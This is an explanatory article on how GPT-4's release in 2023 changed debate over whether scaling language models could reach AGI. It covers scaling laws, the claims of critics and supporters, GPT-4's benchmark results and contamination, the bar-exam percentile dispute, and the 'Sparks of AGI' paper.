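# How GPT-4 changed what researchers and forecasters said about scaling language models to AGI

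## What does it mean to say that scaling could reach AGI, and who believed it before GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, on 14 March 2023. In the months around the release, prominent researchers and public forecasts moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. Some people also came to think that larger versions of existing language models might reach AGI without a fundamentally new idea. This view already had defenders by 2020, and critics had published their objections a year before GPT-4 appeared.

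### How a language model works and what scaling adds

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". The program contains a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the main stage of building the model, a computer works through a very large collection of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about France. To produce text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and predicts again.

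Scaling means improving such a model by using more computing power, data and parameters while keeping the basic method. In January 2020 a team mostly at OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what this buys. They trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded each one's loss, a measure of prediction error: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a test text. With plenty of data and a well-chosen model size, the loss L depended on the computing power C in a simple way:

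L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. A formula like this, called a scaling law, describes how prediction error falls smoothly and by a predictable amount as computing power grows.

Progress is slow because the exponent is small. Ten times the computing power reduces the loss by only 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). A model with a loss of 3 gives the correct token a probability of about 5% (a geometric average). With ten times the computing power, the loss falls to 2.67 and the probability rises to 7%. With a thousand times the computing power, the loss falls to 2.12 and the probability rises to 12%. The gains were dependable, though, since some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

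Kaplan and colleagues said the curve must eventually flatten, because language is not perfectly predictable. They estimated that their formulas would break down at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They also left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks, and warned that a smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in ability. A scaling law can predict the loss of a model that nobody has built yet, but not what the model will be able to do, and most of the disagreement about AGI is about how one relates to the other.

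### Sufficiency and timing are separate beliefs

The sufficiency claim is that scaling existing methods would reach AGI without any fundamental new idea. A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when AGI will arrive, given as a date, a range or a probability by a certain year. People debating AGI in 2023 often conflated the two, although neither implies the other.

Even if scaling is sufficient for AGI, predicting a date requires assumptions about how much scale AGI needs, how fast computing gets cheaper, and how much anyone will pay. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a forecasting model on such assumptions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the model in a review of forecasts from before GPT-4. Cotra used the computation behind natural intelligence, such as that of a human brain over a lifetime or of the whole of evolution, to estimate what training an equivalent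 system would need, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. The estimates of training computation ranged from about 10^24 to 10^52 arithmetic operations. The median date was 2052 for "transformative" AI, a term that concerns AI's effect on the world more than its range of skills. So a person could accept that enough computation would be sufficient and still expect to wait thirty years. Cotra later moved her median to 2040. Epoch AI lists greater confidence in scaling among her reasons, but also a lower bar for what would count as transformative.

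Someone could just as coherently hold the reverse combination, that scaling will fall short but researchers will find the missing ideas quickly. The writer Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, attributed roughly this view to the London laboratory DeepMind. Branwen wrote that DeepMind expected to discover the right algorithms piece by piece, by imitating the parts of a mammalian brain, and to scale up each piece once it worked. Branwen guessed that this would take another decade or two. This is an outsider's reading of the company, so it is only modest evidence of what DeepMind believed.

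Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that scaling was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI, a term he preferred to AGI because even humans are specialised. He thought that fundamental concepts were missing. Some of them might be found soon, but nobody knew how many more were needed, so nobody could say how long it would take. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* (2022) reported his series of posts in May 2022, and the blog entry *Human Level AI* (2022) reproduces the text.

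In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks who had thought human-level AI was decades away, shortened their estimates. That change does not by itself show that they had also accepted the claim that scaling is sufficient to reach AGI.

### Who expected scaling to go far

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and reward), looked back over seventy years of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He found that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in their own knowledge of the subject. That helped for a while and then stalled, and general methods using far more computation overtook it. The essay recommends two such methods, search and learning. It mentions neither language models nor AGI, and its lesson is weaker than the sufficiency claim because a general method that nobody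 had yet invented would fit it as well as the existing ones. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to keep improving but likewise made no prediction about AGI.

GPT-3 gave the optimists evidence for their view. OpenAI published it in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and much the same method. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reported that it could pick up a task from a few examples placed in its input, with no further training. On analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, GPT-3 scored 65% when given examples, while the average college applicant scored 57%. The paper also tested whether readers could tell the model's news articles, which were about 200 words long, from human ones. About 80 Americans judged the output of each model. They were right 86% of the time about a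 deliberately bad model and 52% of the time about GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that GPT-3 could write fluently at that length, but weaker evidence of any deeper ability.

Branwen's essay, which a bibliographic entry dates to 28 May 2020, came close to making the sufficiency claim. It states what Branwen called the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

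Branwen's supporting argument concerns what a model learns during pre-training as its loss, measured here in bits per character, falls. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Learning which letters are common cuts that to about 5, learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together takes it below 3. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. Humans need about 0.7. Branwen reasons that the remaining gap between the model and a human consists of everything beyond spelling and grammar, such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer will not melt, or remembering ten sentences later that a character has died. Each such error adds very little to the average loss, so the model learns these things last. But once it has learned everything else, the loss can keep falling only if it learns them too.

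Branwen acknowledged that the argument shows only that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, not that any feasible amount of text and computation could achieve that loss. Training might need more text than exists, or the network might keep memorizing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's results swayed Branwen, who had expected the curve to bend by about 100 billion parameters but saw GPT-3 pass that size with no bend. The essay also projected that a hypothetical GPT-4 with a thousand times GPT-3's computing power would have a loss about 30% lower. Branwen's answer about what abilities would come with it was "I don't know", and nobody else was known to have a better one.

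On this account, only OpenAI was pursuing the hypothesis, with Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei among the believers there, while Google's laboratories had the hardware but lacked the conviction. That description was soon out of date. By March 2022 DeepMind had trained over 400 models to find the best way to use a given amount of computing power. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported that the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues was wrong. For ten times the computing power, they had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the text, but DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, DeepMind built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, using the same computing budget as its earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.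 Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects.

This gave reasons both for and against the claim that scaling is enough to reach AGI. Laboratories could get more from the computers they had, but they would need much more text, and Hoffmann and colleagues expected large, high-quality datasets to be key to any further scaling. Studying scaling laws also does not commit a laboratory to the view that scaling is enough.

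### Who expected missing ingredients

LeCun set out his alternative in a June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had previewed in February. He starts by comparing a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with self-driving systems, which need millions of trials or labelled examples and still drive worse. He argues that the teenager learns faster because they already have a world model, an internal model of how things behave, acquired mostly by watching. For example, the teenager can expect snow to be slippery without having skidded on it.

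LeCun gave a technical reason why a larger language model could not acquire the same thing by predicting text or video in an interview about the paper, ZDNET's *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*. A dictionary is finite, so a program can compute a probability for every possible next word. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video, and he called attempts to train image systems this way a complete failure. Most of the detail in a video, such as the motion of leaves beside a road, is not worth predicting anyway. His proposed system would therefore predict an abstract summary of what comes next and discard the rest. It would plan by searching for the actions whose predicted outcome best met its objectives. LeCun thought language models might be a component of a future intelligent system, and he admitted that his own design might hit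 obstacles he could not overcome. In 2022 it was a research programme that had not produced a comparable system.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 10 March 2022), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, argued that the scaling laws describe how well models predict words, not how well they comprehend them. He added that the laws are observations and could stop holding, much as Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, arguably slowed after decades. He thought limits might already be showing, citing research in which models larger than GPT-3 began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

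Marcus wanted AI systems to include symbol manipulation, the use of explicit rules over variables. The rule x = y + 2 works for any y, including values nobody has tried before, whereas a neural network does best close to the examples it has seen. As evidence, he cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by 3 to 1. The contest was between game-playing programs, so it provides little direct evidence about language models.

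Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI. It did argue that, but it also suggested that progress was already running out in 2022. A much better model a year later would be strong evidence against that suggestion, but much weaker evidence against the view that AGI needs symbols as well.

The two sceptics disagreed on the remedy. LeCun told ZDNET that he did not know how to add symbolic reasoning to neural networks, and that his design might do the same job without it. Marcus replied in *How New are Yann LeCun's “New” Ideas?* (2022) that he had been saying since 2018 that deep learning needed other techniques alongside it.

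The late-2021 blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* made a prediction that was easier to prove wrong. It predicted that bigger models would be no smarter than GPT-3 in any real sense. They would more readily produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but little would come of it. At most, they might one day serve as parts of an AGI.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

| Date | Event |
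|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 |
| March 2022 | DeepMind publishes Chinchilla |
| April 2022 | Google publishes PaLM, with 540 billion parameters |
| June 2022 | Google publishes Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical and scientific text |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT, a chatbot, to the public |
| February 2023 | Microsoft adds a chatbot to its Bing search engine, running on GPT-4 but not under that name |
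| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Microsoft confirms that Bing has been using it |

The order of these events matters when judging what changed people's minds. Specialists could read about PaLM and Minerva in 2022, but the public could not use either, so many people first saw for themselves what such models could do when they tried ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have done much to change views in December 2022 and January 2023, when GPT-4 could have influenced only the few people with early access. From February the two models' effects are harder to separate, because people trying the new Bing were using GPT-4 but could not have known it until five weeks later.

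## What could GPT-4 do that earlier models could not?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, most of what outsiders knew about its abilities came from the company's launch page and technical report. OpenAI wrote on the launch page that in casual conversation GPT-4 could be hard to tell apart from GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, but that the difference showed once a task was complex enough. To measure the difference, OpenAI tested both models on exams written for people and on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers.

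### The scores OpenAI reported

| Test | What it involves | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | Multiple-choice questions and essays for law graduates in many US states | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 164 short Python programs to write from a description | 48.1% | 67.0% |
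| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems in words, with several steps each | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, scored by a rating like those in chess | 260 | 392 |

GPT-4 answered over 86% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. GPT-3.5 scored 70%, and the best earlier result was 75.2%, from a version of Google's PaLM with extra training. OpenAI also machine-translated the questions into 26 languages. In 24 of them, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 had done in English.

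HumanEval counts a program as correct only if it runs and passes a set of tests. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 on this benchmark, but only about one point higher than a system that had an earlier OpenAI model write many candidate programs, along with tests to choose between them. On GSM8K, a version of Chinchilla that DeepMind had trained specially for such math problems had already scored 87.3%. Unlike earlier models, GPT-4 matched or beat most of the specialised systems without being rebuilt for each test.

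Some of the 35-point gain on GSM8K also came from preparation for the test. OpenAI reported using chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include worked solutions, only for GPT-4. It had also included some of the benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's pre-training data, and it advised readers to treat the score as something between learning from a few examples and training for the test.

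GPT-4 remained weak in other areas. Its Codeforces rating put it below the 5th percentile of human contestants. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones on LeetCode, a site of practice questions for programming interviews. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest, which was below both GPT-3.5's 36 and the 37.5 given for a blank answer sheet. It did no better than GPT-3.5 on two school exams in English language and literature, or on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school. OpenAI acknowledged that the model still invented facts, sometimes made simple reasoning errors and did not learn from experience.

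### Had GPT-4 already seen the questions?

If a model is trained on much of the internet, its training data may include the questions, or even the answers, from tests it is later given. This is called contamination, and it inflates the score. To check for it, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each test question, picked three random 50-character strings from what was left, and searched the training data for them. If any string turned up, OpenAI dropped the question and recalculated the score.

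Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, called this check superficial in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. Dropping the flagged questions also makes the score harder to interpret. On the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, the check flagged 39% of the questions, and GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 167 when they were removed. The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* pointed out that nobody can say whether 167 is good on the shortened test, since no human has taken it and the missing questions may have been the hardest.

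Programming contests allow a better check, because every problem has a publication date and GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. The engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and ten recent ones. It solved all the old problems and none of the new ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that all ten solved problems would be old ones is about 1 in 185,000.

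Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those published before 5 September but none published after 12 September. Greater difficulty is unlikely to explain such a sharp change within a week. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 could also produce a link to the contest it came from, although it had no internet access.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised at least parts of many solutions. It does not lower the Codeforces rating of 392, which was already dismal, because OpenAI had used recent problems for that test. The bar exam was probably free of contamination too, since outside collaborators ran it for OpenAI and seem to have used fresh material. The questions in most of the other exams could not be cleanly sorted by date, so the size of the effect there is unknown. OpenAI's check flagged a quarter of the HumanEval problems,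 and GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the rest, hardly lower than its original 67%. This suggests that contamination made little difference to the HumanEval score, provided the check was reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor also raised an objection that would apply even to a brand-new exam. They argued that a model trained on thousands of similar questions can get by with much shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs, and that professional exams over-reward subject knowledge, which language models have in abundance. They concluded that the scores are very weak evidence of how a model would do a lawyer's actual work. That seems right, but the objection has less force against using the scores to compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which was also trained on an enormous amount of text.

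### The bar exam percentile

GPT-4's most widely repeated result was its bar exam score, which OpenAI placed around the top 10% of test takers, compared with around the bottom 10% for GPT-3.5. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz had already taken GPT-3.5's results as a strong sign that a language model would soon pass the multiple-choice part of the exam. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), they asked GPT-3.5 to rank the four options for each question. The right answer was in its top two 71% of the time and in its top three 88% of the time, compared with 50% and 75% for random ranking.

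The percentile was the weak part of the claim. OpenAI gave no source for it, and the exam's organisers publish no percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure matched a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 falls at the 90th percentile. Using that chart compares GPT-4 with an unusually weak group, because most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

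Martínez recalculated the percentile for other groups. There was no chart for first-time candidates nationally, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve with the known average of 287.6, and calculated the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. This gave a standard deviation of roughly 35 points, which puts GPT-4's score of 298 about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile.

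| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez then ran GPT-4 on the multiple-choice section 50 times, and it averaged 75.6% correct, almost the same as the original 75.7%. Its score depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% with only an instruction to answer the question, and 79.5% with worked examples and a more careful prompt.

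GPT-4's bar exam essay scores are less reliable. The graders were lawyers from the original research team, who had no reported training as bar examiners and no official marking scheme. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland. The state describes these answers only as successful ones by people who passed.

The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported. Martínez has the better case on the percentile, since readers did not take "top 10%" to mean a ranking against people who mostly failed the previous sitting. The correction does not much affect the pass itself. The original researchers' total, 297 after rounding, also clears Arizona's high pass mark of 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. The correction also lowers GPT-3.5, which Martínez put at about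 the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates, so GPT-4 still ranked some 60 percentile points higher.

Most of GPT-4's reported improvement over GPT-3.5 was therefore real. It knew more across dozens of subjects, answered legal questions much better, and was more reliable at short programs and multi-step arithmetic, though its gain in arithmetic was smaller than the raw GSM8K scores suggest. But the evidence does not support the claim that it ranked in the top tenth of bar exam takers, and it improved little on unfamiliar contest problems.

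### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss

Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI forecast how well it would predict text. This forecast got far less attention than the exam results, but it may matter more to the argument about scaling.

The engineers began with small models, trained by the same method as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. They measured each one's loss (its average prediction error) on OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training data. Then they fitted a curve:

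L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing power, and a, b and c are constants chosen to match the small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The last term, c, is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. Including it makes the predicted loss level off, which Kaplan and colleagues had expected but left out of their formula.

Suppose, for example, that three small models have losses of 3, 2 and 1.5, and that each used 100 times as much computing power as the one before. The second drop in loss is half the first. If the drops keep halving, an engineer can extend the curve to forecast a loss of 1.25 for the next model and 1.125 for the one after, which would use 10,000 times the computing power of the largest model trained so far. No amount of further scaling would bring the loss below 1.

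OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was very close. Such forecasts are useful when a training run is too expensive to repeat. The result also extended the evidence for scaling laws, because loss had followed the same curve across a ten-thousandfold range of compute.

OpenAI tried the same method on a skill, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how often it would pass a subset of the HumanEval problems. The forecast used the logarithm of the pass rate. A small model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and a larger one that succeeds once in a hundred both score close to zero, but on a logarithmic scale the improvement is visible and can be extrapolated to larger models. The forecast came close for most of the problems, but it left out the 15 hardest, and GPT-4 did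 worse than expected on the easiest group.

### Why a predictable loss does not reveal which skills will appear

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. *Capability Salience Vector*, a 2025 paper on predicting skills from loss, points out that the usual calculation gives every token equal weight. In a page of prose containing "17 × 24 = 408", only a few characters test arithmetic. A model could lower its loss by predicting those characters better or by predicting commas slightly better, and the average would not show which had improved.

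Skills can also appear abruptly while the underlying improvement is gradual. If a problem takes ten steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 95% per step, it solves 60%. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) summarises the disagreement among researchers about such jumps. Work from 2022 concluded that small models could not be used to predict the abilities of large ones, while later work, including OpenAI's, attributed the apparent unpredictability to the choice of measure. Giving credit for each correct step smooths the curve in this example, but the share of whole problems solved still jumps.

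The evidence since then favours caution. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. After a suitable transformation, performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. In tightly controlled experiments, however, accuracy often does follow a simple curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites some of these experiments, along with findings that training after pre-training makes models of similar computing power differ widely. In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

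According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data that reach the same loss tend to have similar skills, even when their designs differ. The relationship between loss and skill varies widely from task to task, and on some tasks performance gets worse as loss falls. Scaling laws give the resources needed to reach a given loss, but somebody has to build the model and test it to find out what it can do.

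OpenAI cited a task called hindsight neglect as an example of a capability that was still hard to predict. In this task, models had to judge whether a bet was sensible when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. It was one of the winning entries in a competition, held before GPT-4's release, to find tasks on which larger models did worse. Larger models had increasingly judged the bets by their outcomes, but OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolation also works only for skills that people have tested, and no test in 2023 measured progress towards AGI as a whole.

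### What OpenAI withheld, and what has come out since

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training data or computing power, citing competition and safety. It had published GPT-3's size and design, but outsiders could not check how much larger GPT-4 was or what else had changed. People who credited GPT-4's abilities to scale were therefore making an assumption.

It was reasonable to assume that scaling had produced GPT-4's gains. OpenAI called the model the latest milestone in its "effort in scaling up deep learning", and wrote that its capabilities seemed to come mainly from pre-training. After pre-training, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of the exams before this stage and 74.0% after it, so human feedback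 probably did not produce the exam results. This comparison does not separate the effect of more computing power from that of better data or a better design.

OpenAI had changed more than the model's size. It had spent two years rebuilding its training software, designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, and trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" that exposed bugs. This work made larger training runs possible, so it could count as part of scaling, but it may also have got more out of each unit of computing power.

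In 2023 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and was sparse, meaning that it used only some of them for each token, whereas GPT-3 used all of its parameters. Sparse models are usually built as a mixture of experts, which has many sub-networks and sends each token through a few. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide at a company event with a "GPT-MoE" of 1.8 trillion parameters, which many people took to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). The figure remains unofficial, and in August 2026 the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 still called it an industry guess in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*. GPT-4 finished training on 8 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT was released, according to a post relayed in the same article and shared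 by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Training computation is a better measure of a sparse model's scale than parameter count, because unused parameters add little computation. Epoch AI estimates, with what it rates as low precision, that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, took about 1.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and describes this as similar to GPT-4. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23. If GPT-4 took a similar amount to Claude 3 Opus, its training was roughly fifty times larger than GPT-3's. Branwen had imagined a thousandfold increase for a GPT-4. Under the 2020 scaling law, a fiftyfold increase lowers the loss by only about 18%.

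If these accounts are right, GPT-4 was a much larger model with a somewhat different architecture. Mixtures of experts were decades old by then, so the change was hardly the kind of fundamental new idea that sceptics thought was missing. GPT-4 is therefore reasonable evidence that scaling, together with good engineering, was still producing large gains in 2022. Only OpenAI could have measured how much of the gain came from scale alone.

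### GPT-4 beside later systems

By the end of 2025, training runs the size of GPT-4's were routine. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 such runs in a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

GPT-4's scores became outdated just as quickly, especially in contest programming, where it was weakest. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on problems collected as contests opened, before solutions could circulate. On its rating scale, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, reached 1,793 with one attempt at each problem and 2,334 with ten, according to PPC Land. GPT-4's Codeforces rating was 392. But larger pre-training runs can't explain the whole difference, because o4-mini is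 a reasoning model, which OpenAI trained further by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of steps before answering.

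## What did the "Sparks of AGI" paper claim, and on what evidence?

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, fourteen Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The lead author was Sébastien Bubeck, a machine-learning theorist. The paper is about 155 pages long, much of it GPT-4's own output, and it claimed more for the model than exam scores could support. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and its researchers had used an early GPT-4 for six months before OpenAI fine-tuned it for the public, according to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?*

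### What the authors claimed

"Sparks of AGI" made the central claim that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version of" an AGI system, as quoted in Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*. Schreiner, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, also quoted the authors' qualification that they were claiming progress towards AGI, and did not mean that GPT-4 came close to being able to do everything a human can, or that it had motives and goals. By that standard, the authors agreed with their critics that GPT-4 was not an AGI.

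"Sparks of AGI" took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 researchers signed in the Wall Street Journal in December 1994. The statement described "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The authors used "AGI" for a system that shows these abilities at a human level. They thought GPT-4 had some of them and lacked others.

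| Ability in the 1994 definition | What the authors reported about GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and abstract thought | Strong on many coding and mathematics problems, with elementary slips |
| Understanding complex ideas | Strong; it could summarise, translate and discuss a very wide range of subjects |
| Solving problems | Often close to human level, including with the help of software tools |
| Planning | Weak; it could not work out an answer in advance |
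| Learning quickly | Partial; it could use an invented tool after reading a description of it |
| Learning from experience | Missing; it began every session afresh |

Bubeck explained GPT-4's weakness in planning in a 2023 interview for Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*. The model was given an equation such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and had to change one digit on the left to make the total, say, 591. A person would try the digits in turn and find that the 7 must become an 8. GPT-4 named a digit without trying them first, and was usually wrong. The mistake then became part of the text it was continuing, so it went on to justify it.

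GPT-4 did better at arithmetic when it wrote out the steps. The paper gives the example of 116 × 114 + 178 × 157. A model that answers immediately must produce the first digit of 41,170 before it has written down either product. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write down every intermediate step first, it solved all such problems with numbers up to 40, and 90% of them with numbers up to 200. So part of what the paper called a lack of planning may have been a lack of space to write intermediate results.

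Memory and learning were harder to supply with a better prompt. Bubeck said that GPT-4 already had a "lowercase" general intelligence, and that with those two additions he would call it "uppercase" AGI, the field's traditional goal. He didn't include planning, although earlier in the interview he had called its absence a very serious limitation. He also didn't think that an AGI needed a body, or that it had to cope with every possible environment, since people can't do that either.

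### Why the team avoided benchmarks

One reason was contamination. OpenAI would not disclose GPT-4's training data, and Bubeck had evidence that it included test material. Google had hidden a code in the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, so that if a model could reproduce the code, it had probably been trained on those files. GPT-4 could reproduce it. Bubeck concluded that all of BIG-bench was in the training data, but the code shows only that some of it was.

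A different problem with exams written for people is that they don't test abilities that every human candidate can be assumed to have. The team gave GPT-4 mock interviews for software engineering jobs, and it outscored all the human users of the interview site on the one for Amazon. Bubeck warned that this did not mean Amazon could hire it. GPT-4 would not remember today's work tomorrow, and interviewers don't check whether a candidate can do this.

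Some tasks also have no single correct answer. A benchmark for writing film reviews has to compare the model's review with one a person wrote, and may penalise it for being different even when it is better.

Bubeck's remaining reason was that the existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4. He also called the model "absolutely superhuman at coding". Both statements are hard to reconcile with GPT-4's poor results on OpenAI's harder programming tests.

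The team therefore made up tasks that nobody was likely to have put online, and judged the answers themselves. This reduced the risk of contamination, but it left many of the tasks without a score that anyone else could check.

### Stacking eggs and drawing a unicorn

One task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. Bubeck described the answers to the radio programme This American Life, in the episode *Greetings, People Of Earth*. The older ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and then the eggs on the nail. GPT-4's answer was to lay the book flat, arrange the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and put the laptop on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop and the nail on the bottle's cap.

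A good answer has to combine several facts: books are flat, eggs are fragile but nine of them can share a load, and nothing will balance on a nail. A web page is unlikely to have covered these five objects together, so GPT-4 probably combined the facts itself. But the facts are common in ordinary text, so the task does not show that GPT-4 understood objects as someone who has handled them does. A single answer also cannot show how reliable GPT-4 was. Measuring that would require many sets of objects, a marking rule fixed in advance and, preferably, someone to test the answers by building the piles.

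Bubeck's daughter loved unicorns, so he asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. GPT-4's code drew a crude but recognisable animal, with ovals for the head and body, rectangles for legs and a small yellow triangle for the horn. Bubeck was confident that nobody had published a unicorn in TikZ, and he took the picture as evidence that GPT-4 had grasped the concept.

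His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a drawing, so the team ran a better test. They deleted the code for the horn, turned the unicorn to face the other way, then gave the altered code to a new session of GPT-4 and asked it to add a horn. GPT-4 put the horn on the head. A program that could only reproduce a stored drawing would probably have put the horn where it was in the original, so this is evidence against simple copying. GPT-4 must have used the altered code to work out where the head now was.

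That still falls short of showing that a text model can "see", as the paper put it. In a critical blog post, *Sparks of AGI dazzle computer scientists*, Roland offered a simpler explanation, that the model had learned to link words about a mythical animal to the code for matching shapes. On this view, repairing a drawing program is much like correcting a badly formed sentence. Roland also cited the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell's point that many TikZ drawings of fantasy animals were available online for the model to learn from. The horn test makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-4 adapted something similar.

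Two of the team's other favourite examples were less original. In one of their first requests, they asked GPT-4 to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof is over two thousand years old and appears in many textbooks, so only the verse was new. In *An Euclidean coincidence*, Mishra (2023) pointed out that he had given the older ChatGPT the same task months before.

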